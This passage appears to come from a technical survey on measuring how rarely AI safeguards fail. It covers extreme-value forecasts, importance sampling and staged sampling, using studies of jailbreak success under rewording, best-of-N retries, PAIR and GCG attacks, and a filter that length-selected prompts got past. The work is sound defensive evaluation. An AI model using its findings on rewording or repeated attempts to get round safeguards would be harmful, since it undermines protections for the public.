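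For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the straight-line method's average error from 2.2 to 1.3 orders of magnitude. The log-normal method hardly improved, because additional ordinary queries give it little information about the tail. The straight-line method's advantage was greatest for behaviour frequency, where its average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal method. For aggregate risk, the errors were 1.3 and 2.5, respectively.

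A model can give the same harmful information in many different sentences, so the probability of one sentence understates the risk. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably because the probabilities were much larger. When no evaluation query worked more than half the time but one in deployment did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases. But 100 samples usually can't detect a probability far below 1%, so this version works only where the safeguard already fails fairly often.

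Forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its computing budget. Jones and colleagues compared an expensive model that writes good attacks with a cheap one that writes many more for the same money. Choosing between them by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

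### Why a straight line can be wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the same method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They based their score on the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested.

Part of the error in any such forecast is due to chance, because the ten highest scores vary from one evaluation set to the next even if the tail is perfectly straight. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that, with ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the evaluation set, the average forecast is somewhat too high, equal to the expected worst case for a deployment about 4.6 times as large. This bias may explain why fewer than half of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were underestimates.

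The tail can also curve beyond the evaluation set, making the forecast too low if scores rise faster than the line and too high if they rise more slowly.

The most serious error for a safeguard comes from kinds of input that are missing from the evaluation set. Suppose an unusual type of jailbreak makes up one query in 10,000. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, but a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The line then describes only the other queries, however well it fits them. Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation in an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so they were usually missing from an evaluation set of 44 and present in a deployment set of 891.

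Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its worst scores in deployment fall closer to the line. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and greatly lowered the highest probability of a leak. But the new passwords in the test faced the same kinds of attack as the ones in training, so the result doesn't show that the method works for an attack nobody has included. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk.

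### Unseen wordings and repeated attempts

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, forecast risk on unseen queries without fitting a line. They took 309 harmful requests, had another model write 25 rewordings of each, and estimated the elicitation probability of all 7,725 by importance sampling. They used a random 30% as the evaluation set and the remaining 70% as the deployment set. If F is the share of evaluation queries with a p at or below some threshold, then

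chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold = 1 − Fⁿ

For example, if 1% of evaluation queries exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too. The forecasts matched the deployment set well. However, the formula can't extrapolate beyond the evaluation data, so if no evaluation query exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the forecast is zero. Jones and colleagues designed their extrapolation for this case.

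The experiment also tested forecasts mainly for new wordings of familiar requests, because a random split puts some rewordings of almost every one of the 309 requests on each side. Even these forecasts are difficult, because p can vary widely between wordings. For one request, the open model Phi-4 had a p of about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording. A developer who tests a single wording of each request could therefore underestimate the risk by several orders of magnitude.

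An attacker can also keep trying the same request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how many requests will succeed at least once in N attempts. They use the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for attack templates, with each request's chance of success drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With many attempts, the share of requests that have never succeeded then shrinks as a power of N. If a share A of requests has succeeded within n attempts, the forecast for N attempts is

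1 − (1 − A) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from fitting the beta distribution to the successes observed so far. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%.

The test used 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two target models and two graders. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts per request, based on 100 attempts, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that each request will keep succeeding at its observed rate, so it treats a request that failed 100 times as one that can never succeed.

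However, the true success rates after 1,000 attempts were between 72% and 100%, so these failures were not rare. If a safeguard stopped every attempt, there would be no successes to estimate α from. The growth pattern may also differ between attacks. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that adding an adversarial prompt injection can make success grow exponentially with the number of samples instead of polynomially.

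### How easily a tail's shape misleads

Jones and colleagues assume that ξ is zero on their score scale. A developer could instead estimate ξ from the data, but *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such estimates go wrong. Zhou wanted to find out whether models with similar average toxicity and similarly toxic extremes could still differ in tail shape. Zhou gave four open models a standard set of prompts that tend to draw toxic text, and a classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 for toxicity.

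In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to one model's internal representation of its input raised the estimate of ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The pilot had used only the top 5% of scores, or 100 values per condition. The usual large-sample formula puts the standard error of the pilot difference at about 0.26, so chance could easily have produced the pilot result. A goodness-of-fit test on the pilot data had not rejected the generalized Pareto distribution.

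The high values of ξ were also spurious. At 30,000 prompts, the estimates for the four models ranged from 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails, but a score that can't exceed 1 can't have a heavy tail. Many of the most toxic replies scored just below the limit, which distorted the fit. Zhou converted the scores to log odds, which have no upper limit, and refitted the top 1%. The estimates were then between −0.18 and 0, consistent with light or bounded tails.

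Zhou had set five checks before the main runs, and any claim about tail shape had to pass all of them.

| Check | Requirement | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Similar averages | The models' mean scores differ by less than a set tolerance | Three of the six pairs of models |
| Similar extremes | The means of their worst tenth of scores also differ by less than a set tolerance | Two more pairs |
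| Enough data | At least 500 values above the threshold, and about 1,570 to detect a difference of 0.1 in ξ | The difference of 0.28 |
| Good fit | A statistical test does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution | The heavy tails on the 0-to-1 scale |
| Stability | ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentile points | A difference of 0.139 that passed the other checks at one threshold out of five |

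The 95% confidence intervals for the two models also had to be separate, and their ξ values had to differ by more than 0.1. No pair met all the conditions. Only one pair was similar enough for a proper comparison, so Zhou's result is weak evidence that tail shapes never differ, though it is much better evidence that a careless analysis would have reported a difference.

The checks for similar averages and extremes matter only when comparing models, but the other three apply to any forecast from a tail. Jones and colleagues' score already avoids the problem with bounded scales, since it nearly equals log odds for probabilities near 1. Fixing ξ at zero also avoids a noisy estimate. But if that assumption is wrong, the data can't correct it, and ten scores are far too few to test it. An estimate of ξ from ten values would have a standard error of around 0.3, and in the earlier example an error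 of 0.28 tripled the distance between the threshold and the forecast.

A developer can at least check whether fitting the line to the top 20 or 50 scores, instead of the top ten, changes the forecast. They can also use the first 1,000 queries to forecast the worst score among 10,000, then run all 10,000 and compare. If either check fails, a forecast for a million queries deserves little trust.

### Forecasts when real attacks are nearly absent

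All these forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the evaluation. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and study only attackers who don't adapt. For each question in their main experiment, one model wrote all the queries from one set of instructions, so a forecast for 90,000 queries applies to 90,000 more outputs from the same model and instructions. An adaptive attacker's queries come from a different distribution, and the fitted line provides no information about it. The published defences that failed against adaptive attacks show how large the difference can be.

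The developer also has to choose n, which should count only attack queries. If one exchange in ten million is an attack, a billion exchanges contain only 100 attacks, fewer than most of the evaluation sets that Jones and colleagues used. Extrapolating to larger numbers then adds little, and the forecast's accuracy depends mainly on whether the test queries resemble those 100. The method is more useful when a single attacker uses an automated tool to generate many queries. A developer with the same tool can generate 1,000 queries, measure their elicitation probabilities and forecast the highest probability among 100,000.

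Jones and colleagues propose handling changes in queries by continuing to measure during deployment. The developer would track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, refit the line as new queries arrived, and forecast how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk. This is sensible for failures that ordinary users can trigger, because live traffic contains plenty of relevant queries and their elicitation probabilities can rise before a failure occurs.

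Refitting the line helps much less with attacks that almost never occur. If one exchange in ten million is an attack, a million exchanges have a 90% chance of containing none, so the ten highest scores would probably all come from people with innocent questions about biology. Refitting would then make the line fit harmless exchanges better. Getting ten real attacks to fit would take about 100 million exchanges and a reliable way to recognise attacks, which is the ability in doubt. If the first real attack used a new method, the developer would get no warning from the line, and the attack might succeed before the developer could refit it.

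Refitting on red-team results makes more sense. When someone discovers a new kind of jailbreak, the developer can generate many variations, measure how close each comes to working, and fit a separate line for that kind, so that thousands of common attacks don't obscure a rare kind. The same approach might work for a classifier if each attack is scored by how narrowly the classifier caught it, but none of these studies tried that.

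Each line still requires accurate elicitation probabilities for its highest-scoring queries. Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute, but estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes much more. If a query has a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, ordinary sampling takes about a million answers to that query to find one.

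## Estimating rare failures by importance sampling

One harmful answer shows that a failure can happen, but estimating how often it happens takes about a hundred times as many samples. Write μ for the true failure probability. After N independent samples, the typical relative error of the estimate is about

1 / √(Nμ)

A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. Collecting them takes about 10 million samples if μ is 1 in 100,000, and about 100 billion if μ is 1 in a billion, and all of these samples need grading.

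Importance sampling avoids most of this work. It draws samples from a proposal distribution, an altered version of the real one in which failures are common, and then corrects the failure count for the change.

### The estimator and the ideal proposal

Let P(x) be the probability that the tested model gives answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The failure probability is

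μ = sum over all x of P(x) × h(x)

If Q(x) is the probability of the same answer under the proposal, multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = sum over all x of Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

This is an average over answers drawn from Q. To estimate it, the developer draws N answers from the proposal, adds up P(x)/Q(x) for the harmful ones, and divides by N. The ratio P(x)/Q(x), called the importance weight, is less than 1 for answers that the proposal produces more often than the tested model does. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the tested model can.

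Suppose the safeguard fails on 10% of samples from the proposal distribution, and these failures have an average weight of 1 in 10,000. Among 1,000 samples, about 100 are failures, and their weights add up to about 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 100,000. If the failures all have equal weight, the relative error is about 9.5%. Plain sampling would need more than 10 million samples to match that.

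Unequal weights increase the error. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split it into two parts. If r is the proposal's failure rate, and V is the variance of its failures' weights divided by the square of their mean, then

(relative error)² = (1 − r + V) / (N × r)

In the example, if the weights' standard deviation is three times their mean, V is 9 and the relative error rises from 9.5% to 31%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 10,000 samples.

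The ideal proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the tested model does:

Q(x) = P(x) × h(x) / μ

Every weight then equals μ, so a single sample gives μ exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing μ, but it shows that a good proposal has to make failures frequent without changing their relative frequencies.

Language models suit this method because they assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) they generate. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its weight is a product of ratios, one for each token. Small differences between the models therefore compound. If the proposal gives each token 1.1 times the probability that the tested model does, a 50-token answer has a weight of about 1/117, and a 500-token answer about 2 × 10⁻²¹.

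Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that under fairly general conditions importance sampling needs roughly e^D samples. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the tested model's failures and the proposal, a standard measure of how far apart the two distributions are. For plain sampling, e^D is 1/μ, where μ is the probability of failure, and a better proposal lowers e^D. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, worked out the exact minimum sample size. They also found signs that plain sampling may converge faster once there are enough samples for both methods to work, so importance sampling is mainly useful when failures are too rare for plain sampling.

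### Rare inputs

Researchers have used importance sampling to estimate how often a model does something it shouldn't when prompts arrive at random, and how often its answers are harmful when the same prompt is sent repeatedly.

The work on inputs starts with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often a random input would make a language model choose a particular rare token. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. Each model always chose its most likely next token, so only the input was random.

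The researchers first ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to establish the true probabilities. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, plain sampling would almost never produce most of these tokens.

Both of their importance-sampling methods favour inputs that give the target token a high score:

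Q(x) proportional to P(x) × e^(score(x)/T)

The constant T controls how strongly the proposal favours such inputs. The simpler method scores each input token separately by estimating how much it raises the target's score on average. This misses combinations, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two input tokens match. The other method uses the model's score for the whole input and explores inputs by a random walk that replaces one token at a time. Wu and Hilton adapted the walk's steps from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks.

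They also tried two methods that run the model on ordinary inputs, record its internal activity, and extrapolate, without searching for failing inputs. One splits each record of the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. In principle, 65,536 records give about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The other method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

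Both importance-sampling methods performed better than the recombination method, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. Scoring tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, while the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The results also varied between kinds of input.

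These scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Many of the methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer estimating an unknown failure rate would not have true probabilities to fit the curve to.

Despite their results, Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that do not search for failures, because importance sampling can only count the failures it finds. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled number that nobody can feasibly trace back to an input. Searching for an input that produces one particular hash would find nothing, so the estimate would be zero. Treating the hash as random gives the right answer, 1 in 2²⁵⁶, without a search. The search would also fail for a model that misbehaves only after a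 secret password. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work by estimating how much probability lies in the region of a model's internal activity that produces the rare output.

The experiments are far from a real attack, since the inputs were random tokens and the failure was a single token, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to produce more realistic inputs. For a safeguard, that model could write attacks.

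### Rare answers to the same question

The work on outputs estimates the elicitation probability, which extreme-value forecasts also start from. Angell and colleagues first showed how much can be missed by checking only a single answer. They asked five open models 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks. They recorded one answer to each question, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, and then drew 10,000 random answers.

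| Model | Questions answered harmfully when asked once | Questions answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when each question is asked once, but over 10,000 samples per question, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to noticeably more of the questions. Some of these apparently harmful answers may be grading errors. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers would flag about 63% of the questions even if every answer were safe. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader made such errors less often than that, at least on that model's answers.

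Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues made a less safe copy of each model to use as the proposal. They drew answers from the copy, graded them, and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. The weights varied more the further the copy moved from the original, so the most harmful copy was not necessarily the best proposal. They used a tenth of the questions to choose a proposal for each model. They could also blend the copy's predictions with the original's, so that any answer the original could give remained possible.

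The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

However, the comparison left out questions for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answers. It therefore supports the method for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000 but provides little evidence for smaller ones. For one question, the method estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, which nobody could check by plain sampling. That estimate could be far too low if the less safe copy rarely gives the kinds of harmful answer that Phi-4 would give.

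### Methods from autumn 2026

Later methods build the proposal differently or use its samples in another way.

| Method | What it requires | Rarest failures checked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Some failures, to choose the proposal | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Iterative Unalignment | A training signal related to the failure | About 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computation for single-word events |
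| Amplify, Locate, Estimate | Two versions of the model, one of which has had more safety training | A few in 100,000 | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |

Yang and colleagues designed Iterative Unalignment for failures so rare that nobody has an example to start from. The method trains a proposal to produce the failure more often, using a signal that only has to be related to the failure. For an AI agent that might delete important data, the signal could be how likely the agent is to issue a delete command.

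They tested the method on 319 events in two fairly small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word in a short text, because averaging the model's own next-word probabilities gives an accurate reference value even for very rare words. In one test, with 50-token texts and event probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true value. Plain sampling needed about 92 million, or roughly 3/μ, in line with the rule of three. The method used about 950 times less computation than plain sampling, including the computation for training the proposal.

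The savings were smaller for more complicated events. When the event was three given words appearing in any order, which had a probability of about 4 in a million, the method used 196 times fewer samples but only 11 times less computation. For a similar event with a probability of 0.7%, it used about 146 times more computation than plain sampling, because training the proposal took far more computation than generating the few hundred samples it replaced. None of the events was a harmful answer from a large model, for which the savings could be quite different.

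The third method comes from *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026). It builds on a proposal called logit-path extrapolation, which mixes the tested model's predictions with those of a less safe variant. (Logits are the scores that a model converts into token probabilities.) The developer measures the failure rate at several mixtures where failures are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to the tested model. For example, if the failure rate falls from 30% to 3% to 0.3% in equal steps, three more steps would bring it to 3 in a million.

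The straight line is an observed pattern that no theorem guarantees. It can also miss failures that the less safe variant doesn't share with the tested model. Suppose the tested model makes one kind of mistake in 1 in 10,000 answers and another in 1 in 100,000, but the variant makes only the second kind. Adding more of the variant makes the second kind more common without affecting the first, so extending the line back to the tested model gives an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is 11 in 100,000.

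Amplify, Locate, Estimate needs only one batch of graded answers. The developer starts from the safer version of a model and moves back towards the less safe one, often beyond it, until failures are common. The developer chooses where to stop by measuring how much the model's predictions have changed, which requires no grading. The developer then grades about 1,000 answers and makes two estimates from them. One uses importance weights. The other uses the failures' token probabilities to calculate how fast the failure rate is changing at that point, and extends a straight line from there.

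Reichherzer and colleagues tested the straight-line estimate on versions of the open model Qwen3-8B that wrote insecure code, such as a password check whose running time leaks information. The estimate was within a factor of three of direct counts for 37 of 41 failure rates. It was usually less accurate than importance weighting when the proposal reproduced the right failures, but much safer when the proposal missed them.

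### When the proposal misses half the failures

The most serious weakness of importance sampling is under-coverage, where the proposal rarely produces some of the failures that contribute to μ. Suppose μ is 1 in 100,000, and two kinds of failure each contribute half of it. The proposal produces the first kind in 10% of samples and the second in one sample in a billion. In 1,000 samples, the developer will see about 100 failures of the first kind, each with a weight of about 1 in 20,000, and almost certainly none of the second. The estimate will be about 1 in 200,000, half the true rate.

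Nothing in those samples reveals the mistake. The weights are nearly equal, so the calculated relative error is only 9.5%, and the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 6 in a million, well below the true value of 10 in a million.

The estimator is still correct on average. About one run in a million would include a failure of the second kind, which has a weight of 5,000. That run's estimate would be about 5, which is impossible for a probability, and it would offset the underestimates from the other runs. A developer who does only one run will almost certainly get an estimate that is half the true rate.

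The usual check on importance weights is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For 100 failures with equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one failure has 99 times the weight of each of the others, it falls to about 4, a warning that half the estimate comes from that one failure. But the formula includes only the failures in the sample. In the example with two kinds of failure, the effective sample size is close to its maximum of 100, although half the failure probability is missing from the sample.

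Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that the variance observed in the samples is an unreliable sign of convergence. Yang and colleagues show the same problem in a small simulation, where most batches missed the half of the failures that the proposal neglected, so the weights looked far more equal than they were. They use the effective sample size as rough feedback during training, but not as evidence that the proposal covers every failure.

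Reichherzer and colleagues measured under-coverage for 12 failure rates on longer pieces of code. They collected real failures by brute force and checked what share also appeared among the proposal's failures. The table shows four of these cases. An estimate of 1 matches the direct count.

| Real failures that the proposal also produced | Importance-sampling estimate | Its 95% interval | Straight-line estimate |
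|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.013 | 0.008 to 0.020 | 1.31 |
| 12% | 0.041 | 0.021 to 0.091 | 0.12 |
| 94% | 0.80 | 0.50 to 1.33 | 1.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.66 to 1.36 | 1.21 |

In the first case, importance sampling gave an estimate about a seventy-fifth of the true rate, and its interval implied reasonable precision. In another case with no coverage, one rare failure happened to appear in the batch, and its large weight pushed the estimate to 11 times the direct count. The straight line was much more accurate in the first case but gave only an eighth of the true rate in the second, so it doesn't solve the problem either.

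Coverage is hard to check because it depends on the tested model's failures, which the developer cannot collect. Beh and colleagues' exact condition is that, for a typical failure of the tested model, the weight divided by μ must be much smaller than the number of samples. In the example with two kinds of failure, that ratio is 500 million for half of the real failures, but the developer has drawn only 1,000 samples.

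A developer with even a few real failures, perhaps from red-teaming or an earlier incident, can calculate their importance weights. A weight millions of times larger than those in the sample would show that the proposal neglects that kind of failure. The developer can also compare estimates from several proposals. If they disagree by more than chance allows, at least one proposal is probably missing some failures. Even if the estimates agree, all the proposals may miss the same failures.

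Plain sampling gives an upper limit on μ whatever form the failures take. By the rule of three, 10,000 answers without a failure put μ below about 3 in 10,000. Importance sampling may put μ at 1 in a million, but the evidence that μ is below 3 in 10,000 then depends on the proposal covering the failures that matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids a proposal by sampling in stages from the original model only.

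### What the estimate means for a safeguard

Importance sampling estimates the probability of failure for one prompt, or for a stated distribution of prompts. This probability differs from a determined person's success rate, because that person can retry, reword the request or look for a jailbreak.

The chance of succeeding at least once over repeated attempts can be calculated directly from the elicitation probability. Rewording is harder to account for because it can change that probability by orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues estimate that an even chance of success would take more than 100 billion attempts on the question where Phi-4's probability was 5 in a trillion, but about 460 on one simple rewording.

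For attacks that take many exchanges, Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user's replies and multiplying the importance weights across turns. The estimate would then depend on how realistic the simulated user was, and the weights would vary more with every turn. These problems matter for biological misuse because Anthropic's threat model assumes that an attacker needs help over a long period.

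To apply the method to a model protected by a classifier, a developer could count an answer as a failure only if it is harmful and the classifier lets it through. The formula stays the same, but none of these studies tested such a system. The less safe copy might also produce harmful answers that the classifier easily recognises, and too few of the kind that the classifier misses, which are the failures that matter most.

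The calculation also requires the probability of each sampled answer under both the tested model and the proposal. Developers have these probabilities for their own models, and anyone can calculate them for a model whose weights are public. An outside evaluator who receives only text from a commercial service cannot calculate the importance weights, so they depend on the developer for access or for the estimate itself.

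Reweighting a red team's results to match the mix of real attacks is also a form of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can be used for importance sampling if someone can calculate the required probability ratios. A language model provides the probabilities of its own answers, but nobody has such probabilities for human attackers. Reweighting also can't account for a kind of attack that the red team never tried.

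## Estimating rare failures in stages

Staged methods estimate the probability of a rare failure by sampling from the original distribution, reaching the failure through a series of more common events, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Unlike importance sampling, they don't need a proposal distribution that covers every important kind of failure. Structural engineers have used one such method, subset simulation, for more than two decades.

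### A chain of more likely events

A river can't rise above ten metres without passing six and eight. The probability of a ten-metre flood is therefore the probability of passing six metres, times the probability of passing eight once it has passed six, times the probability of passing ten once it has passed eight. In general, if each event in a chain F₁, F₂, … contains the next, and the last is the failure F, then

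P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F given the event before it)

Five steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. None of the five is hard to measure. Subset simulation picks the intermediate events as it runs:

1. Draw a set of inputs from the original distribution, run the system on each, and score how close it came to failing.
2. Keep the tenth of the inputs with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the threshold.
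3. Make slightly altered copies of the survivors until the set is back to its original size. If an altered copy scores below the threshold, discard it and repeat the input it came from.
4. Take the top tenth of the new set, raise the threshold, and continue until the threshold reaches the level that counts as failure.
5. Multiply together a factor of 0.1 for each completed stage and the share of the last set that failed.

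Step 3 alters the copies using a rule that favours inputs in proportion to their original probability. The new set should then resemble what a developer would get by sampling the original distribution for much longer and keeping only inputs above the threshold. If the altered copies stay too close to the few survivors they came from, the probabilities estimated in later stages will be wrong.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares how many samples the two methods need. For a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, subset simulation with 20,000 samples per stage needs about 100,000 in total, while plain sampling needs 10 million for a relative error of 10%. If the subset simulation samples were independent, the relative error of the estimate would be about 5%. Copies resemble each other, which increases the error, but a fourfold increase in variance would bring it only to about 10%.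 For a failure ten times rarer, subset simulation needs one more stage of 20,000 samples, while plain sampling needs 100 million samples in total.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often a prompt makes a model generate at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. They began by sending 1,000 random prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The top tenth of responses were longer than 878 tokens. In the next two sets, the threshold rose to 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the fourth set reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The run took 3,700 prompts, and plain sampling with the same number would have found about one such response. One run of this size is still imprecise, with a relative error of at least 17%.

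The estimate applies only to the prompts that the researchers chose to sample. Eshra and colleagues sampled strings of tokens that they picked at random using a small model's vocabulary, and choosing a different small model changed some estimates by a factor of more than 50. They therefore say that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They checked four of their other estimates against plain sampling and found good agreement, but they do not claim accuracy for rarer events.

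### Measuring closeness to failure

Subset simulation works well for response length because a response of 8,000 tokens is closer to 20,000 than one of 800 is. Many safety failures have no such scale. If a grader only marks answers as harmful or harmless, nearly every answer in the first set gets the same mark, so there is no top tenth to keep. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) recommends a graded substitute that tends to rise with the real failure, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text. A developer could also use the score a classifier gives each answer before applying its blocking threshold.

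The score must also rise on the way to each kind of failure. Otherwise the estimate will usually leave that kind out, a problem similar to under-coverage in importance sampling. For example, some coded requests work only when every character is right. Their close variants all score too low to survive, so the method won't reach the working requests through small alterations.

The score can also select for something the developer didn't intend. In the test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the first set of prompts but about 30% of the fourth. Blocked prompts don't produce long responses, so selecting for length also selected for getting past the filter. Eshra and colleagues were studying wasted computation, but someone testing a safeguard would want this effect.

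### SCARCE and a population with some attackers

Wang and colleagues designed SCARCE for failures that nobody knows how to score by hand. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that failures and normal cases tend to lie in different regions. A "ruler" measures how far each embedding lies towards the failures. One of the simplest rulers measures position along a line from the average normal case to the average failure. The stages then work as before.

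The first test used images of handwritten digits, where random distortions changed an image classifier's answer about 0.40% of the time. The five best learned scores all estimated this rate almost exactly. Subset simulation with a conventional score estimated 0.96%, and its average error was 400 to 500 times as large as theirs. However, plain sampling can easily measure a rate of 0.4%, so this test supports learned scores but doesn't show that they work for very rare failures.

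The second test was about jailbreaks. It models a population of users in which a fraction η is adversarial and assumes that everyone else contributes essentially no jailbreaks:

jailbreak rate in the population ≈ η × jailbreak rate among attackers

This is the same product of prevalence and miss rate as before, and a log with no incidents is not enough to estimate the two separately. To measure the rate among attackers, Wang and colleagues used PAIR, an automated method in which one language model revises its attack after each reply. They ran it for 20 turns on each of 2,016 goals, about half of them harmful, against a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. A second model, Llama Guard, judged the answers. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, so if the prevalence η is 1 in 1,000, the population's rate is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000.

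The scores come from Llama Guard's internal activity while it reads an answer. A high score doesn't always mean a jailbreak, so the stages estimate only the probability of a high score, and two figures from labelled conversations convert it. Precision is the share of high-scoring conversations that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score high. Multiplying the high-score probability by precision gives the probability of a high-scoring jailbreak, and so does multiplying the jailbreak probability by recall. Therefore

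jailbreak probability = high-score probability × precision / recall

With the best ruler, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, for values of η from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The reference values were uncertain by an average of 27.9% in either direction, so this result doesn't show that the method is accurate to 2.6%. Wang and colleagues describe the result as agreement within the reference's uncertainty. The match may be close partly because the estimates and the reference values used the same collection of attacks.

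In other tests, accuracy depended heavily on the score and the calibration. A ruler that had worked well on handwritten digits was off by 56.6% on jailbreaks. When the researchers switched to GCG-style attacks, which add computer-optimised strings of characters to a request, the old calibration gave an error of about 42%. Recalibrating on the new attacks reduced the error to 2.9%, but this requires labelled examples of those attacks succeeding. A developer whose safeguard has never visibly failed has no such examples from deployment and has to create them.

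Precision also depends on how common jailbreaks are, as with flags on ordinary traffic. Suppose 30% of jailbreaks get a high score, as does one in 100,000 harmless conversations. If one in 10,000 conversations is a jailbreak, precision is 75% and the formula gives the right answer. If the true rate is one in a million, precision falls to about 3%. A developer who kept using 75% would overestimate the jailbreak rate by a factor of 26.

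SCARCE therefore doesn't supply either of the quantities that can't be observed in deployment. The developer has to choose the adversarial fraction, η, and the miss rate comes from staged attacks and labelled successes. In this experiment, jailbreaks were rare only because η was small. If attackers succeed 10% of the time, about 900 ordinary test attacks are enough to measure that rate with a relative error of 10%, and multiplying it by η gives the same population rate without any stages. The method would be more useful for a safeguard that stops nearly every attack, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one.

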